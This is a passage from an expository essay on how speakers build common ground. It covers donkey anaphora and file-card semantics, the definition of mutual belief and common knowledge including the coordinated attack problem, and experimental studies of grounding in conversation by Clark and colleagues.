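In the early 1980s Hans Kamp and Irene Heim independently developed theories that avoid the problem. On both theories, "a donkey" introduces a new referent y, with the condition that y is a donkey, rather than meaning "there is a donkey". "Every" then covers all the referents in the first part of the sentence together, so the sentence means that for every x and y, if x is a man, y is a donkey and x owns y, then x beats y. A man with two donkeys gives two pairs to check, so he has to beat both animals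 for the sentence to be true.

Kamp and Heim's analysis may be right for donkeys, but it requires too many coins per driver in "Everyone who had a coin put it in the parking meter". Nobody would call that sentence false just because one driver kept some change. Webber's analysis, on the other hand, requires too few donkeys per man.

### What a set of worlds leaves out

Heim's theory is also the easiest to compare with Stalnaker's, because it starts from a similar idea of updating. Heim pictured the listener as keeping a file, with a card for each thing under discussion. According to Linglib's *Heim (1982)*, the theory's main claims are that an indefinite phrase opens a new card that lasts beyond its sentence, that a card opened under negation lasts only within the negated part, and that each sentence updates the file in turn.

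The file determines a set of possibilities rather than a set of worlds, and each possibility consists of a world and a choice of individual for every card. Suppose someone says "Bill has a car", and in one of the remaining worlds Bill has a black car and a red one. That world appears in two possibilities, one for each car that the card might stand for. "It is black" removes the possibility with the red car and keeps the one with the black car. This also accounts for Wendy's till receipt, since the new card can stand for either shirt and nobody has to say which.

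The difference becomes visible when two sentences are true in exactly the same worlds. (The usual example in semantics involves marbles, but Ann and Ben are assembling a desk.) Ann can say either of these about its ten screws:

- "Exactly one of the ten screws isn't in the bag."
- "Exactly nine of the ten screws are in the bag."

Both sentences remove the same worlds from the context set. But if Ann then says "It's under the couch", Ben will follow her easily only if she chose the sentence about the one screw. The sentence about the nine lets him infer that a screw is missing, but it doesn't give him an entity for that screw.

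A defender of the context set can correctly reply that Ann's choice of sentence is also common ground, so the worlds do differ. But Ben would still need a rule for which forms of words provide something for "it" to refer to, and the context set doesn't include one. Heim and Webber provide such a rule.

Heim's formal theory is less like a card file than the file metaphor suggests. Historians kept cards to record what they had learned about each topic, with cross-references between them. Zeevat argues in *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief* that Kamp's and Heim's theories both departed from this metaphor to handle logical complexity, and that they didn't need to.

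### "This" and "that"

People also refer back to things that nobody has mentioned with a noun phrase. If someone says that Bruce played the *Moonlight Sonata* for three days, the "it" in "It led to his being evicted" refers to the whole event, while the "it" in "Marcia didn't believe it" refers to the claim that he did so. For her later paper, Webber examined 177 consecutive uses of "it", "this" and "that" in written prose. Of the 96 that referred to the content of one or more clauses, 81 were "this" or "that". Of the 81 that shared a referent with a noun phrase, 79 were "it". She describes the analysis as informal, but the difference is very large.

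When a speaker uses "that" to refer to something said earlier, the listener can't pick just any stretch of talk as the referent. In one example, John builds a robot for a joint project with Mary, having learned about robotics in a course, and Mary teaches the robot to play the saxophone. "That took her six months" refers to the teaching, and "That earned them both As" refers to the whole story. No continuation seems to make "that" refer to the course and the saxophone lessons but not the building of the robot. The remark about the course only explains how John could build the robot, so it doesn't form a unit with what Mary did.

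Webber represents such units as a tree that grows as the listener takes in each clause. A new clause can join only along the tree's right-hand edge, which runs from the whole discourse down to the latest clause. She claims that "this" and "that" can refer only to units along the edge. This restriction closely resembles the account of attention by the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner.

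Another of Webber's examples is about two houses for sale. If a speaker describes House A in full, adds "But that's all I know about it", and moves on to House B, the remark sounds natural. If the speaker instead compares the houses feature by feature, first the bedrooms, then the bathrooms and the price, "That's all I know about House A" sounds odd, although the listener has learned the same facts. So the listener's model must reflect how the speaker grouped the information as well as the information itself. Webber acknowledges an exception, since stressing "that" can force it to refer to an earlier unit.

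Finding the right stretch of talk still doesn't settle the referent. Webber borrows a distinction from the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, whose example is a waiter who points at a ham sandwich and says "He is sitting at table 20." The waiter points at the sandwich and refers to the customer who ordered it. Similarly, when somebody announces "They've promoted Fred to second vice president", all of these replies point to the same words:

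| Reply | What "that" refers to |
|---|---|
| "That's a lie." | the act of saying it |
| "That's false." | the proposition |
| "That's a funny way to describe the situation." | the description |
| "When did that happen?" | the event |

Webber doesn't think the listener already had four entities in his model. The reply causes him to add the one needed to understand it, much as he added the side door.

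### When the two models differ

The speaker and listener build separate models, which can differ even when neither person has made a factual mistake. When a speaker says that Bruce gave Wendy five dollars, she may be thinking of a sum of money or of five one-dollar bills. If the listener has a set of bills in mind, "It was more than he gave Sue" may leave him unsure what "it" refers to. If he has a sum in mind, he will have the same difficulty with "them" in "One of them was counterfeit."

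A listener can also end up with too many entities. If Ann mentions a desk and later complains about "the monstrosity", Ben may not realise that she still means the desk, and wonder what else they own. A listener can also have too few. In a story that Webber discusses, Babar the elephant packs his crown in a little red bag, and in Paris his wife Celeste opens "the little red one" and finds a flute. "This is not your bag!" she cries. The reader, who had assumed there was one red bag, now needs two, and has to describe the new one as the bag that Celeste is opening, that holds a flute and that isn't the one Babar packed. Conversely, Webber allows for the discovery that two entities with compatible descriptions are the same thing.

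A pronoun that doesn't fit the listener's model can help him correct it. Someone who took the five dollars to be a sum can think of bills instead when he hears "them". Webber points out that working out a pronoun can help the listener understand the earlier sentence, just as understanding the earlier sentence can help him work out the pronoun. A pronoun that fits doesn't prompt this correction. Ann's "it" fitted both the green couch in her model and the purple one in Ben's, so neither of them noticed that they had different couches in mind.

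In Webber's later paper, a conversation succeeds if both people think their models agree, so Ann and Ben's conversation was a success. This definition explains why people can talk without inspecting each other's minds, but it seems too weak, because the movers will still bring the wrong couch even though Ann and Ben both thought their models agreed.

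## When is a belief mutual rather than merely shared?

Suppose the shop texts Ann that the couch will arrive on Friday, and separately sends Ben the same text. Ann and Ben now have the same belief, but it isn't common ground, just as with Betty's separate emails to Fred and Barney. Geurts objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a set of worlds alone can't show the difference, because the same set could represent their common ground if the shop had sent one text to both of them.

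Stalnaker's later definition of common ground also includes what people believe about each other's beliefs. It is hard to say how many such beliefs are needed before a belief people happen to share becomes common ground.

### Counting levels

Mutual belief is usually defined in levels. People believe p at level 1 if they all believe p. They believe it at level 2 if they all believe that they all believe p, and at level n + 1 if they all believe that they believe it at level n. The belief is mutual if they hold it at every level.

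The computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define common knowledge in the same way. They write Ep for "everyone in the group knows p", E²p for E(Ep), and Cp for the whole series Ep, E²p, E³p and so on. People can know only what is true, but Fred and Barney's common ground can include the false claim that Napoleon was Greek. Most definitions of common ground therefore use belief or, in Stalnaker's case, treating as true, rather than knowledge.

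The best-known argument for going beyond level 2 comes from Clark and Marshall's *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, which uses a series of stories about a Marx brothers festival. Ann and Ben (Bob in the original) read the early edition of a newspaper together, which lists *A Day at the Races* as that night's movie at the Roxy. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Later Ann asks Ben, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?" She means *Monkey Business*, and the stories differ in who has seen the correction.

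| Version | What happens after the early edition | What Ann can't count on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ann sees the correction by herself. | Ben knows the right film. |
| 3 | Ben circles the correction. Ann finds his circle, but he has no way of knowing that she has. | Ben knows that she knows. |
| 4 | Ann marks the correction, then secretly watches Ben find her mark. | Ben knows that she knows that he knows. |
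| 5 | Ben circles the correction and watches Ann find his circle. Ann sees him watching in a mirror, but he doesn't notice. | Ben knows that she knows that he knows that she knows. |

In version 2, Ben will think of the wrong film. In version 3, he knows the right one but thinks Ann doesn't, so he will probably take her to mean *A Day at the Races*. In version 4, he knows that Ann has seen the correction but thinks she assumes he hasn't, so he may still decide that she means *A Day at the Races*. Clark and Marshall argue that the same method yields a new story for any number of levels.

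Versions 2 and 3 are convincing, but I'm less sure that anyone would misunderstand Ann in version 4.

Ben knows the film and knows that Ann knows it, and he may never wonder what she thinks he thinks. Clark and Marshall remark that anything more complicated than version 4 "can be obliterated by one glass of decent sherry". The later versions do show, as a point of logic, that no finite number of levels rules out every misunderstanding.

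In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, each extra level changes what people can do. Two children in a group, Alice and Bob, have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. The first time, everyone says no, because Alice can see Bob's mud and Bob can see hers. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and the second time they both say yes.

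The children learned something new from the father's announcement, even though they could all already see mud. Before he spoke, Alice thought she might be clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud. So she knew that somebody was muddy, but not that Bob knew it. In general, k muddy children need level k to work out that they are muddy, and before the announcement they have only level k − 1. Telling each child privately would not have helped.

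### Chains of possible worlds

Possible worlds give a more compact definition. Join two worlds with a line labelled "Ann" if Ann can't tell which of them she is in, and do the same for Ben. Halpern and Moses show that people know p at level k exactly when p is true in every world you can reach by following k lines. They have common knowledge of p when it is true in every world you can reach by following any number of lines.

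For example, let p be the proposition that the couch arrives on Friday. Ann placed the order, so the shop always texts her if p is true, and it sometimes texts Ben too. Both know this about the shop. The possibilities are as follows.

| World | Is p true? | Who gets a text? | Worlds Ann can't rule out | Worlds Ben can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | Ann and Ben, separately | w1, w2 | w1 |
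| w2 | yes | Ann | w1, w2 | w2, w3 |
| w3 | no | nobody | w3 | w2, w3 |

Suppose they are in w1. Ann can't tell w1 from w2, but p is true in both, so she believes p. Ben has a text, so he knows he is in w1 and believes p too. But for all Ann knows they are in w2, where Ben has no text and can't rule out w3, in which the couch isn't coming. So Ann doesn't believe that Ben believes p. A chain leads from w1 to w2 through Ann's uncertainty, and from w2 to w3 through Ben's. Since p is false in w3, it isn't a mutual belief. (Ben does believe that Ann believes p, so the two of them aren't in the same position.)

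If the shop had sent one text showing both numbers, Ann could have ruled out w2. No chain would then have led out of w1, and p would have been a mutual belief.

This also partly answers Geurts's charge. The worlds that Ann or Ben can't rule out in w1 are w1 and w2, and p is true in both. The context set consists of every world that chains can reach, including w3. The lines between the worlds show how someone arrived at a set, which the set alone doesn't.

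The example's lines run both ways, which suits knowledge. A model of belief needs one-way arrows because beliefs can be false. If someone wrongly believes that Wilma has a cold, their arrows lead from the real world only to worlds in which she has one, and none lead back.

### Can anyone have infinitely many beliefs?

A diagram with a single world can represent mutual belief at every level, but it isn't obvious that a person can. For two people, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 propositions in the first four levels. The total is 120 for three people and over 11,000 for a guide with nine tourists. Clark and Marshall point out that if Ann had to check infinitely many conditions before asking about the film, and each check took a moment, she would never ask.

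Geurts thinks the worry about time is mistaken. A short statement such as "everyone believes it at level n, for all n" can represent the whole series, so nobody has to check the levels one by one. He thinks the real problem is whether people actually have infinitely many distinct beliefs, which depends on what a belief is. He doesn't think the logic of possible worlds settles this, because it also implies that everyone who believes anything believes Pythagoras's theorem, and that anyone who believes Napoleon was Greek also believes that they believe it, and so on for ten levels.

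One response is to define mutual belief with only a few levels. The philosophers Kent Bach and Robert Harnish used three, allowing that spies or deceptive intimates might go higher but doubting that a whole community could. Three levels probably cover most conversations, but not the case of the muddy children. If four children are muddy, they already know at level 3 that somebody is, so on a three-level definition their father's announcement adds nothing to their mutual knowledge, even though they could never work out that they are muddy without it.

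Clark and Marshall also doubt that people normally check even three or four levels. In one study they cite, fewer than a third of twelve-year-olds could describe cartoons that required the third level, although children of six to eight already use phrases such as "the dog" appropriately much of the time. They admit that this isn't conclusive, since the study required children to talk explicitly about thoughts about thoughts. Adults can count levels when they have to. People's answers to Clark and Marshall's stories like those about the Roxy suggested that they were counting levels, though they had more trouble as the stories became more complicated.

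Stephen Schiffer suggested that most of the levels are implicit knowledge. An Oxford don who has never considered whether his maternal grandmother was married to Mussolini still knows that she wasn't. Geurts replies that the don would agree to this at once if asked, but nobody would readily agree that they know something at level 76. The reply seems right if people have to know the higher levels, but it has less force if they only have to be able to work them out, given enough time.

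### A situation that everyone can rely on

David Lewis had taken roughly that approach in 1969, by replacing beliefs with reasons to believe. On his account, p is common ground in a group if there is a situation S that meets three conditions:

1. Everyone has reason to believe that S holds.
2. S indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that S holds.
3. S indicates to everyone that p.

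Suppose the shop sends one text to both Ann and Ben saying that the couch is coming on Friday. Both then have reason to believe that the shop sent them this text and that the couch is coming. The text also indicates to Ann that Ben has reason to believe it was sent to both of them. If she can expect him to draw the same conclusions as she does, she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe that the couch is coming. Ben can reason in the same way about Ann, and each can then apply the reasoning to the other's conclusion, and so on without end. Separate texts would not support this reasoning, because Ann's text would give her no information about Ben's.

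Nobody has to work through all of this. Lewis called it "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". People can have a reason to believe something without believing it, so they need to form only the first few beliefs, and only when they matter. Lewis called the result "common knowledge" but later regretted the name, since it consists of neither knowledge nor belief. His informal proof was incomplete, though several philosophers and economists have since repaired it.

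Clark and Marshall used a version of Lewis's conditions to resolve their paradox. They argue that Ann looks for a good basis for mutual knowledge instead of checking levels. The best basis is physical co-presence. If Ann and Ben are sitting at a table with a candle between them, and each can see the other looking at it, she only has to assume that he is rational and is paying attention at the same time as she is. When the evidence is weaker, she has to assume more.

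| Basis | Example | What else Ann has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Physical co-presence, earlier | a candle they looked at before | Ben remembers it |
| Linguistic co-presence | a candle she has just mentioned | Ben understood her and remembers it |
| Indirect co-presence | the wick of that candle | Ben knows that candles have wicks |
| Community membership | George Washington | they both know that they belong to a community in which everyone has heard of him |

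These bases roughly match the ways people refer to things. Speakers point at what is physically present and say "that", use pronouns for what they have just mentioned, and use proper names for what a whole community knows. A new discourse entity also needs linguistic co-presence if both people are to rely on it.

Clark (1996), in *Using Language*, adds that people need the same basis for a mutual belief. Suppose a father and son both think it is common ground that the father will be home at six. The father thinks so because he left a note for his son, who never read it, and the son thinks so because he left a note for his father, who never got it. They agree about the time, but neither is justified in thinking it is common ground.

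### Commitments instead of beliefs

Geurts has an alternative in which common ground consists of commitments. A commitment, on his account, is a relation between two people and a proposition. Write C(x, y, p) for "x is committed to y to the truth of p". If Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof, Fred is committed to Barney to the truth of that proposition. If Barney goes along with it, he is committed to Fred in turn, and they share the commitment. Barney might instead say, "Are you sure? I've never seen any squirrels in our neighbourhood." He then accepts that Fred has the commitment but doesn't take it on himself. ("Accept" has a different meaning here from Stalnaker's, which is treating as true.)

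Geurts's acceptance principle is that nobody can be committed to another person unless that person accepts the commitment:

If C(x, y, p), then C(y, x, C(x, y, p)).

He supports it with the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's remarks about promises. If Fred tells Wilma that he will mow the lawn and she replies that he must be joking, he hasn't made a commitment that she can hold him to.

The principle generates levels because it produces another commitment, to which it applies again. Suppose Fred (F) and Barney (B) share a commitment to p.

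1. C(F, B, p) and C(B, F, p).
2. By the principle, C(B, F, C(F, B, p)) and C(F, B, C(B, F, p)).
3. By the principle again, C(F, B, C(B, F, C(F, B, p))), and the same with the names exchanged.

The series is infinite. Geurts also assumes that anyone with a commitment is committed to having it, which gives the remaining combinations. On this account, any commitment two people share is automatically common ground, whereas they can share a belief by accident.

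Infinitely many commitments are less troubling than infinitely many beliefs, because people can have commitments without representing each one mentally. Someone who signs a contract, for example, takes on obligations they have never thought about. The account also explains the case of the driver who hints at a bribe, since the driver and the officer can both believe that a bribe is on offer without the driver being committed to having offered it.

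The commitment account fits the candle example less well. Ann and Ben can look at the candle in silence, and it is hard to see what commitment either has made to the other. Geurts suggests that mutual belief brings mutual commitment by default, but he admits that his arguments for this need more work.

Geurts's main opponents explain speech acts by the speaker's intentions to affect the hearer, a view that Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, calls intentionalism. Rakoczy and Behne (2019), in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?*, point out that on theories in Grice's tradition even basic conversation requires beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, which young children don't appear to have. This gives psychologists who study children a reason to be interested in Geurts's focus on commitments. Geurts thinks both approaches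 are needed, because someone who says "I'll mow the lawn" both expresses an intention and takes on a commitment.

### One person's side of a mutual belief

Only an observer who could see into both their minds could be certain that Ann and Ben mutually believe something. Ann has only her own beliefs, including beliefs about what is mutual. The full definition of mutual knowledge requires that Ann knows p, that Ben knows p, that Ann knows that Ben knows p, that Ben knows that Ann knows p, and so on. In what Clark and Marshall call a one-sided definition, Ann needs only the statements that begin with "Ann knows". She uses those that begin with "Ben knows" when she considers what he knows.

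One-sided mutual belief can be mistaken. Clark imagines looking at a shell on the beach with his son. He thinks they mutually believe it is a snail shell, while his son thinks they mutually believe it is a conch. They may not discover the mismatch until Clark asks what his son thought of the snail shell and the boy says, "What snail shell?" Ann and Ben make the same kind of mistake about the two couches. When they act on their common ground, each is acting on their own belief about what it contains.

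One-sided belief also makes deception easier to describe. To get his son to a surprise party, Clark might tell him that the neighbours want to show him their new dog. The son then thinks that he and Clark mutually believe this, while Clark believes only that his son thinks so.

A person can mistakenly believe that a belief is mutual, but Halpern and Moses prove that if one member of a group knows that something is common knowledge, then it is. People in conversation can't usually be that certain, though, and a single agent, human or artificial, can store only its own beliefs about what is mutual.

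### Generals and messengers

The coordinated attack problem shows how hard it is to reach common knowledge through messages that might not arrive. The computer scientist Jim Gray formalised it in 1978, and according to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) it was the first distributed-systems problem to be proved unsolvable. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If they attack together they will win, but if only one attacks he will lose, so neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy might capture the messenger.

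General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows it, so B sends an acknowledgement. When that arrives, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that the acknowledgement got through, so A has to acknowledge it, and so on. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge. As *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out, the generals never reach common knowledge this way, even if every message arrives.

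Halpern and Moses prove that no cleverer scheme would work. Suppose some scheme lets the generals attack after a certain number of deliveries, and consider the last message. Its sender attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must attack together or not at all, its receiver has to attack even if it gets lost. The scheme would therefore work without that message. Repeating the argument removes every message, and then B has never heard of the attack, so the only safe scheme is never to attack.

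More generally, messages that may fail to arrive cannot create common knowledge that wouldn't have arisen without them. If the generals share a clock, they can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock, but they cannot have common knowledge of anything that depends on the messenger.

Uncertain timing can prevent common knowledge even when messages are reliable. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, consider a message that always arrives after either one or two seconds, where the receiver doesn't know when it was sent. Two seconds after sending it, Ann knows that Ben has it. But Ben may have only just received it, and may think that Ann sent it one second ago and can't yet be sure it has arrived. So Ann doesn't know that Ben knows that she knows he has it. A second later she does, but the next level of knowledge is still missing, and so on. Common knowledge in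 the usual sense has to reach everyone at the same instant, so strictly speaking, people never get it from a video call, a handshake or looking at a candle together.

That seems like a fault in the definition, and Gonczarowski and Moses change the definition to fix it. They ask what Ann knows as she sends the message and what Ben knows as he receives it, even if the two moments are hours apart. On their definition, a note sent by carrier pigeon can create common knowledge, provided that pigeons always arrive. In their version of the attack, the messenger always gets through but takes between one and two hours. One general sends him at about noon and starts preparing for an attack at sundown, and the other starts preparing when the messenger arrives. The plan works even though neither general knows exactly when the other got ready.

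The new definition fixes the problem of timing, but it doesn't help if the pigeon might die on the way. In that case, people can settle for less than certainty. Gray's generals need certainty because attacking alone would be a disaster. When a failed attack would do only limited harm, Gonczarowski and Moses replace common knowledge with a version in which each level need only be probable enough. Halpern and Moses suggest that people can also safely assume that something is common knowledge if they will never encounter anything inconsistent with that assumption. Ann and Ben can therefore arrange over a bad phone line to meet at the shop, and act on it after one "OK", since they would lose only an afternoon if one of them didn't turn up.

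## How do speakers establish that they have been understood?

Unlike the generals, Ann and Ben can stop confirming after one "OK". Starting in the 1980s, Herbert Clark and his colleagues studied how people in conversation decide that they can stop.

In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue that theories of common ground leave a gap when listeners fail to understand what speakers mean. Suppose someone says "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. The listener may be distracted, may hear "She's sleeping", may think "she" is Diane, or may conclude that Connie is leaving her husband. The speaker then adds one thing to what she takes to be common ground, while the listener adds something else or nothing. Later remarks that rely on the first one can make their beliefs about the common ground differ even more.

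Clark and Schaefer argue that speakers look for positive evidence of understanding as well as for signs of trouble, because a listener who has misheard or fallen asleep won't object. They call the work of giving and getting this evidence grounding. Stalnaker, by contrast, assumes that an assertion succeeds unless somebody objects. Some theories, such as Kamp's, make the stronger assumption that listeners understand whatever a speaker says.

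### Presenting and accepting

On Clark and Schaefer's model, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. Ann presents an utterance for Ben to consider, and Ben then accepts it by giving her evidence that he thinks he has understood. The contribution is complete when they mutually believe that he has understood her well enough for current purposes. ("Accept" means accept as understood, so it differs from Stalnaker's word for treating as true.)

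Clark and Schaefer took their examples from a large collection of British conversations that researchers had secretly recorded in and around universities. In one, a man who wants to know how much time off somebody called Norman gets says, "How much does Norman get off". The other man says "pardon", hears the question again, and replies, "oh, only Friday and Monday". The first man's question was a good one the first time, but he hadn't yet succeeded in asking it. The answer let him check that he now had. A reply of "about six hundred pounds a month" would have shown that the other man thought the question was about pay.

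The model distinguishes five kinds of evidence, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. Suppose Ann has just said, "The movers are coming at half past eight."

| Kind of evidence | What Ben might do |
|---|---|
| Continued attention | He keeps looking at her and seems untroubled. |
| Relevant next contribution | "Then I'll set the alarm for seven." |
| Acknowledgement | "Uh huh." |
| Demonstration | "So before the shops open." |
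| Display | "Half past eight." |

The order looks doubtful in places. Ben's remark about the alarm gives Ann better evidence than "uh huh", which people also say when they have stopped listening. A display shows that Ben heard the words, but he could repeat a sentence without understanding it. Displays are most useful when the exact words matter. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the operator's number back more than 70% of the time.

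Ben's "uh huh" is also an utterance, and Ann has to understand it. If she acknowledged it, he would have to acknowledge her acknowledgement, and so on without end, as with the generals. Clark and Schaefer propose that people expect to need weaker evidence at each round. In one recorded exchange, a speaker gives a book's number as "F six two". The other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the other says "thanks very much". By moving on to thanks, the second speaker gave enough evidence of having understood the "yes" without acknowledging it separately.

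People also vary how much they say before they look for evidence of understanding. In the British recordings, half of all turns were 13 words or shorter, and during longer turns listeners typically said "yes" or "m" after about nine words. One speaker giving an address over the phone divided it into six parts and waited for the listener to accept each one. Another, unsure of a name, mentioned "a man called Annegra?" with rising intonation. The listener said "yeah, Allegra", and the speaker carried on with the corrected name.

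### Matching figures

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, had already studied this in the laboratory. They seated eight pairs of students on either side of a screen and gave both students in each pair the same 12 cards, which showed abstract, tangram-like figures with no obvious names. One student, the director, had the cards in a fixed order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did the task six times, and the experimenters reshuffled the cards between rounds. Only 2% of the cards ended up in the wrong place.

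Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as looking like a person ice skating with two arms out in front, and by the fourth round was calling it "the ice skater". The following table shows how often three things happened, as a percentage of the figures placed in each round.

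| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director identifies the figure and matcher accepts at once | 18 | 55 | 75 | 80 | 88 | 84 |
| Matcher adds a detail and asks the director to confirm it | 37 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Director or matcher goes back over a figure after accepting it | 35 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Matchers helped to write the descriptions. One director described a figure as a person carrying something, with a hat upside down. "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" asked the matcher. The director agreed, and in the next round used the matcher's description. (Peter Heeman and Graeme Hirst later built a planning model of this kind of repair.)

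Directors also used fewer words towards the end of each round, which could just be because the matcher had fewer cards left to choose from. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that if this were the whole explanation, the decline would have been as steep in the sixth round as in the first. Directors used 4.6 fewer words with each position in the first round but only 0.4 fewer in the sixth, by which time the pairs had settled on names. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a director who needs only eight words for a figure can't keep cutting 4.6 words at every position.

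Speakers might also shorten their descriptions because they get better at describing a figure with practice, but this is at most part of the explanation. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer found in the 1960s that people shortened their descriptions less when they spoke into a tape recorder, and Galati and Brennan (2010) report much less shortening when the listener is silent or imaginary. The listener's replies therefore matter too. Researchers separately dispute whether speakers also keep a record of what a particular partner knows.

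Speakers often start with descriptions that they know are inadequate, such as "what's-his-name", or leave a sentence for the listener to finish. Older theories, which held that a speaker tries to find the shortest description that will identify the thing, don't explain this. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain it by the principle of least collaborative effort, which says that speaker and listener try to minimise their combined work, from the start of a contribution until they both accept it. A speaker has little time to plan and often can't tell which description a listener will find helpful, so it may take less work to offer a rough description and let the listener improve it than to search for a perfect one. The principle also explains why speakers prefer to correct their own slips, since a correction by the listener usually takes extra turns.

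The evidence fits the principle but doesn't quite establish it. The pairs clearly talked less as they went on, but nobody in the experiment measured the effort of planning a description or making sense of one, so it is harder to say whether they did the least total work they could have.

### Listeners who can't join in

If listeners help to shape what speakers say, someone who hears every word but can't speak should understand less. Michael Schober and Clark tested this in 1989 by having a third person, an overhearer, try to arrange the figures while listening to a director and a matcher. Clark and Krych (2004) report in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* that overhearers make more errors than the people the speaker is addressing. The director moves on when the matcher is satisfied, even if the description means nothing to the overhearer. The difference is hard to explain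 by the speaker's words alone, because both listeners hear the same words.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) list other tests that support the theory, including some with partners who differ in expertise and some with partners who try to hide from an overhearer what they are referring to. Every study on the list is by Clark or one of his co-authors, so the tests are less independent than one might expect from their number.

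Clark and Krych studied what speakers look at while they talk. They had 28 pairs of students build ten small Lego models. In each pair, a director had a finished model that the builder couldn't see, and told the builder how to copy it. Half the directors could see the builder's blocks and hands, and a low barrier hid them from the other half.

In Clark and Krych's experiment, a director told a builder how to assemble models from blocks. Pairs averaged 90 seconds and 213 words per model when the director could see the builder's work, and 194 seconds and 450 words when the director couldn't. Both groups were accurate, with errors in only 12 of the 280 models. When the director couldn't see the blocks, the builder had to report where each one had gone and the director had to confirm it. On the one model that Clark and Krych timed in detail, this checking took up 21% of the time, compared with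 5% for pairs whose director could see the work.

The transcripts show actions taking the place of words. One director, who could see the blocks, told her builder, "Take a short blue." The builder picked one up, the director looked at it and told her where to put it, and the builder put it there without saying anything. Other builders held up a block, or held it just above where they thought it should go, as if to ask whether it was right. Directors often answered by changing an instruction mid-sentence. Seeing each other's faces, however, made no measurable difference. In this task the blocks were evidence that the builder had understood, while a face could show little more than that the builder was paying attention.

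Ten more directors recorded their instructions on tape for ten other builders to follow later. The directors could study each model for as long as they wanted, and the builders could pause and rewind. These builders got 39% of the models wrong, compared with 5% for pairs who could talk but whose director couldn't see the blocks. The most accurate pair using a tape did only as well as the least accurate pair who could talk. The builder with the worst tape got all ten models wrong, and when Clark and Krych gave the same tape to a second builder, that builder got nine wrong, so the instructions seem to have been mainly at fault. Professional writers manage without immediate feedback, as Clark and Krych acknowledge, but they have training and can revise.

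### What the medium costs

Clark and Brennan generalise this result. Every way of grounding an utterance takes effort, and the amount depends on the medium. They predict that people will use the available technique that takes the least effort for the two of them together. The table shows some of the differences between four of the media they discuss.

| | Face to face | Telephone | Typing on linked terminals | Email |
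|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two share the same surroundings | yes | no | no | no |
| They can hear each other | yes | yes | no | no |
| They receive messages roughly as the other produces them | yes | yes | yes | no |
| They can send and receive at the same time | yes | yes | no | no |
| They can reread messages | no | no | yes | yes |
| They can revise messages before sending them | no | no | no | yes |

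Saying "okay" takes little effort face to face, because Ben can say it at the right moment without interrupting Ann. If he types it, he may interrupt her next message, and by the time it arrives she may be talking about something else. In email, he has to send a whole message to say it. Changing speakers also takes more effort in email, so people try to do more in each message. But Ann can take an hour to choose her words without Ben noticing, whereas an unexplained pause in conversation would make him wonder what was wrong.

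Figures for British conversations are consistent with this. Clark and Schaefer cite the linguist Anna-Brita Stenström, who found that questioners followed an answer with a spoken response such as "m" 36% of the time face to face and 50% on the telephone, where nobody can see a nod. Traum notes that the frequency and style of acknowledgements vary widely between media. In *Communicative Effectiveness of Written versus Spoken Feedback*, Fox Tree and Clark (2013) also use constraints on grounding to explain differences between video chat and instant messaging.

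Clark and Brennan name eleven costs but give no common unit for comparing them. Their theory easily explains why people nod less on the telephone. But when one cost rises as another falls, as when a typist chooses between a quick, clumsy message and a slow, clear one, the theory can explain either choice afterwards but has trouble predicting which the typist will make.

### Keeping track of what isn't grounded yet

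Clark and Schaefer's model poses a further problem for a computer that takes part in conversation. They admit that the two men who discussed Norman could tell only in retrospect when the question had been understood, because the questioner might still have rejected the answer. Someone studying a transcript can work in retrospect, but a computer has to decide what to do after each utterance.

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Traum replaced the two phases with a small set of grounding acts that participants can recognise as they happen. A speaker can initiate a unit of talk, continue it or repair it. A listener can acknowledge the unit or request a repair. Either can ask for an acknowledgement ("Did you get that?"), and the speaker can cancel the unit ("Never mind").

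Poesio and Traum combined these acts with Kamp's theory of reference, which they thought greatly simplified how people update the common ground. The freight planners whose conversations they modelled talked over microphones and headphones, without seeing each other, and mostly in fragments. Much of their talk served only to keep their views of the common ground aligned.

So the model separates utterances that the participants have grounded from those they haven't yet grounded. Suppose Ann is on the phone to Ben about the new desk.

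| What happens | Grounding act | Not yet grounded | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann says, "The desk is coming" | initiate | a desk is coming | nothing |
| She adds, "on Thursday." | continue | it is coming on Thursday | nothing |
| Ben asks, "Tuesday?" | request repair | the same, with the day in doubt | nothing |
| Ann says, "No, Thursday." | repair | it is coming on Thursday | nothing |
| Ben says, "Oh, right." | acknowledge | nothing | Ann has told Ben that the desk is coming on Thursday |

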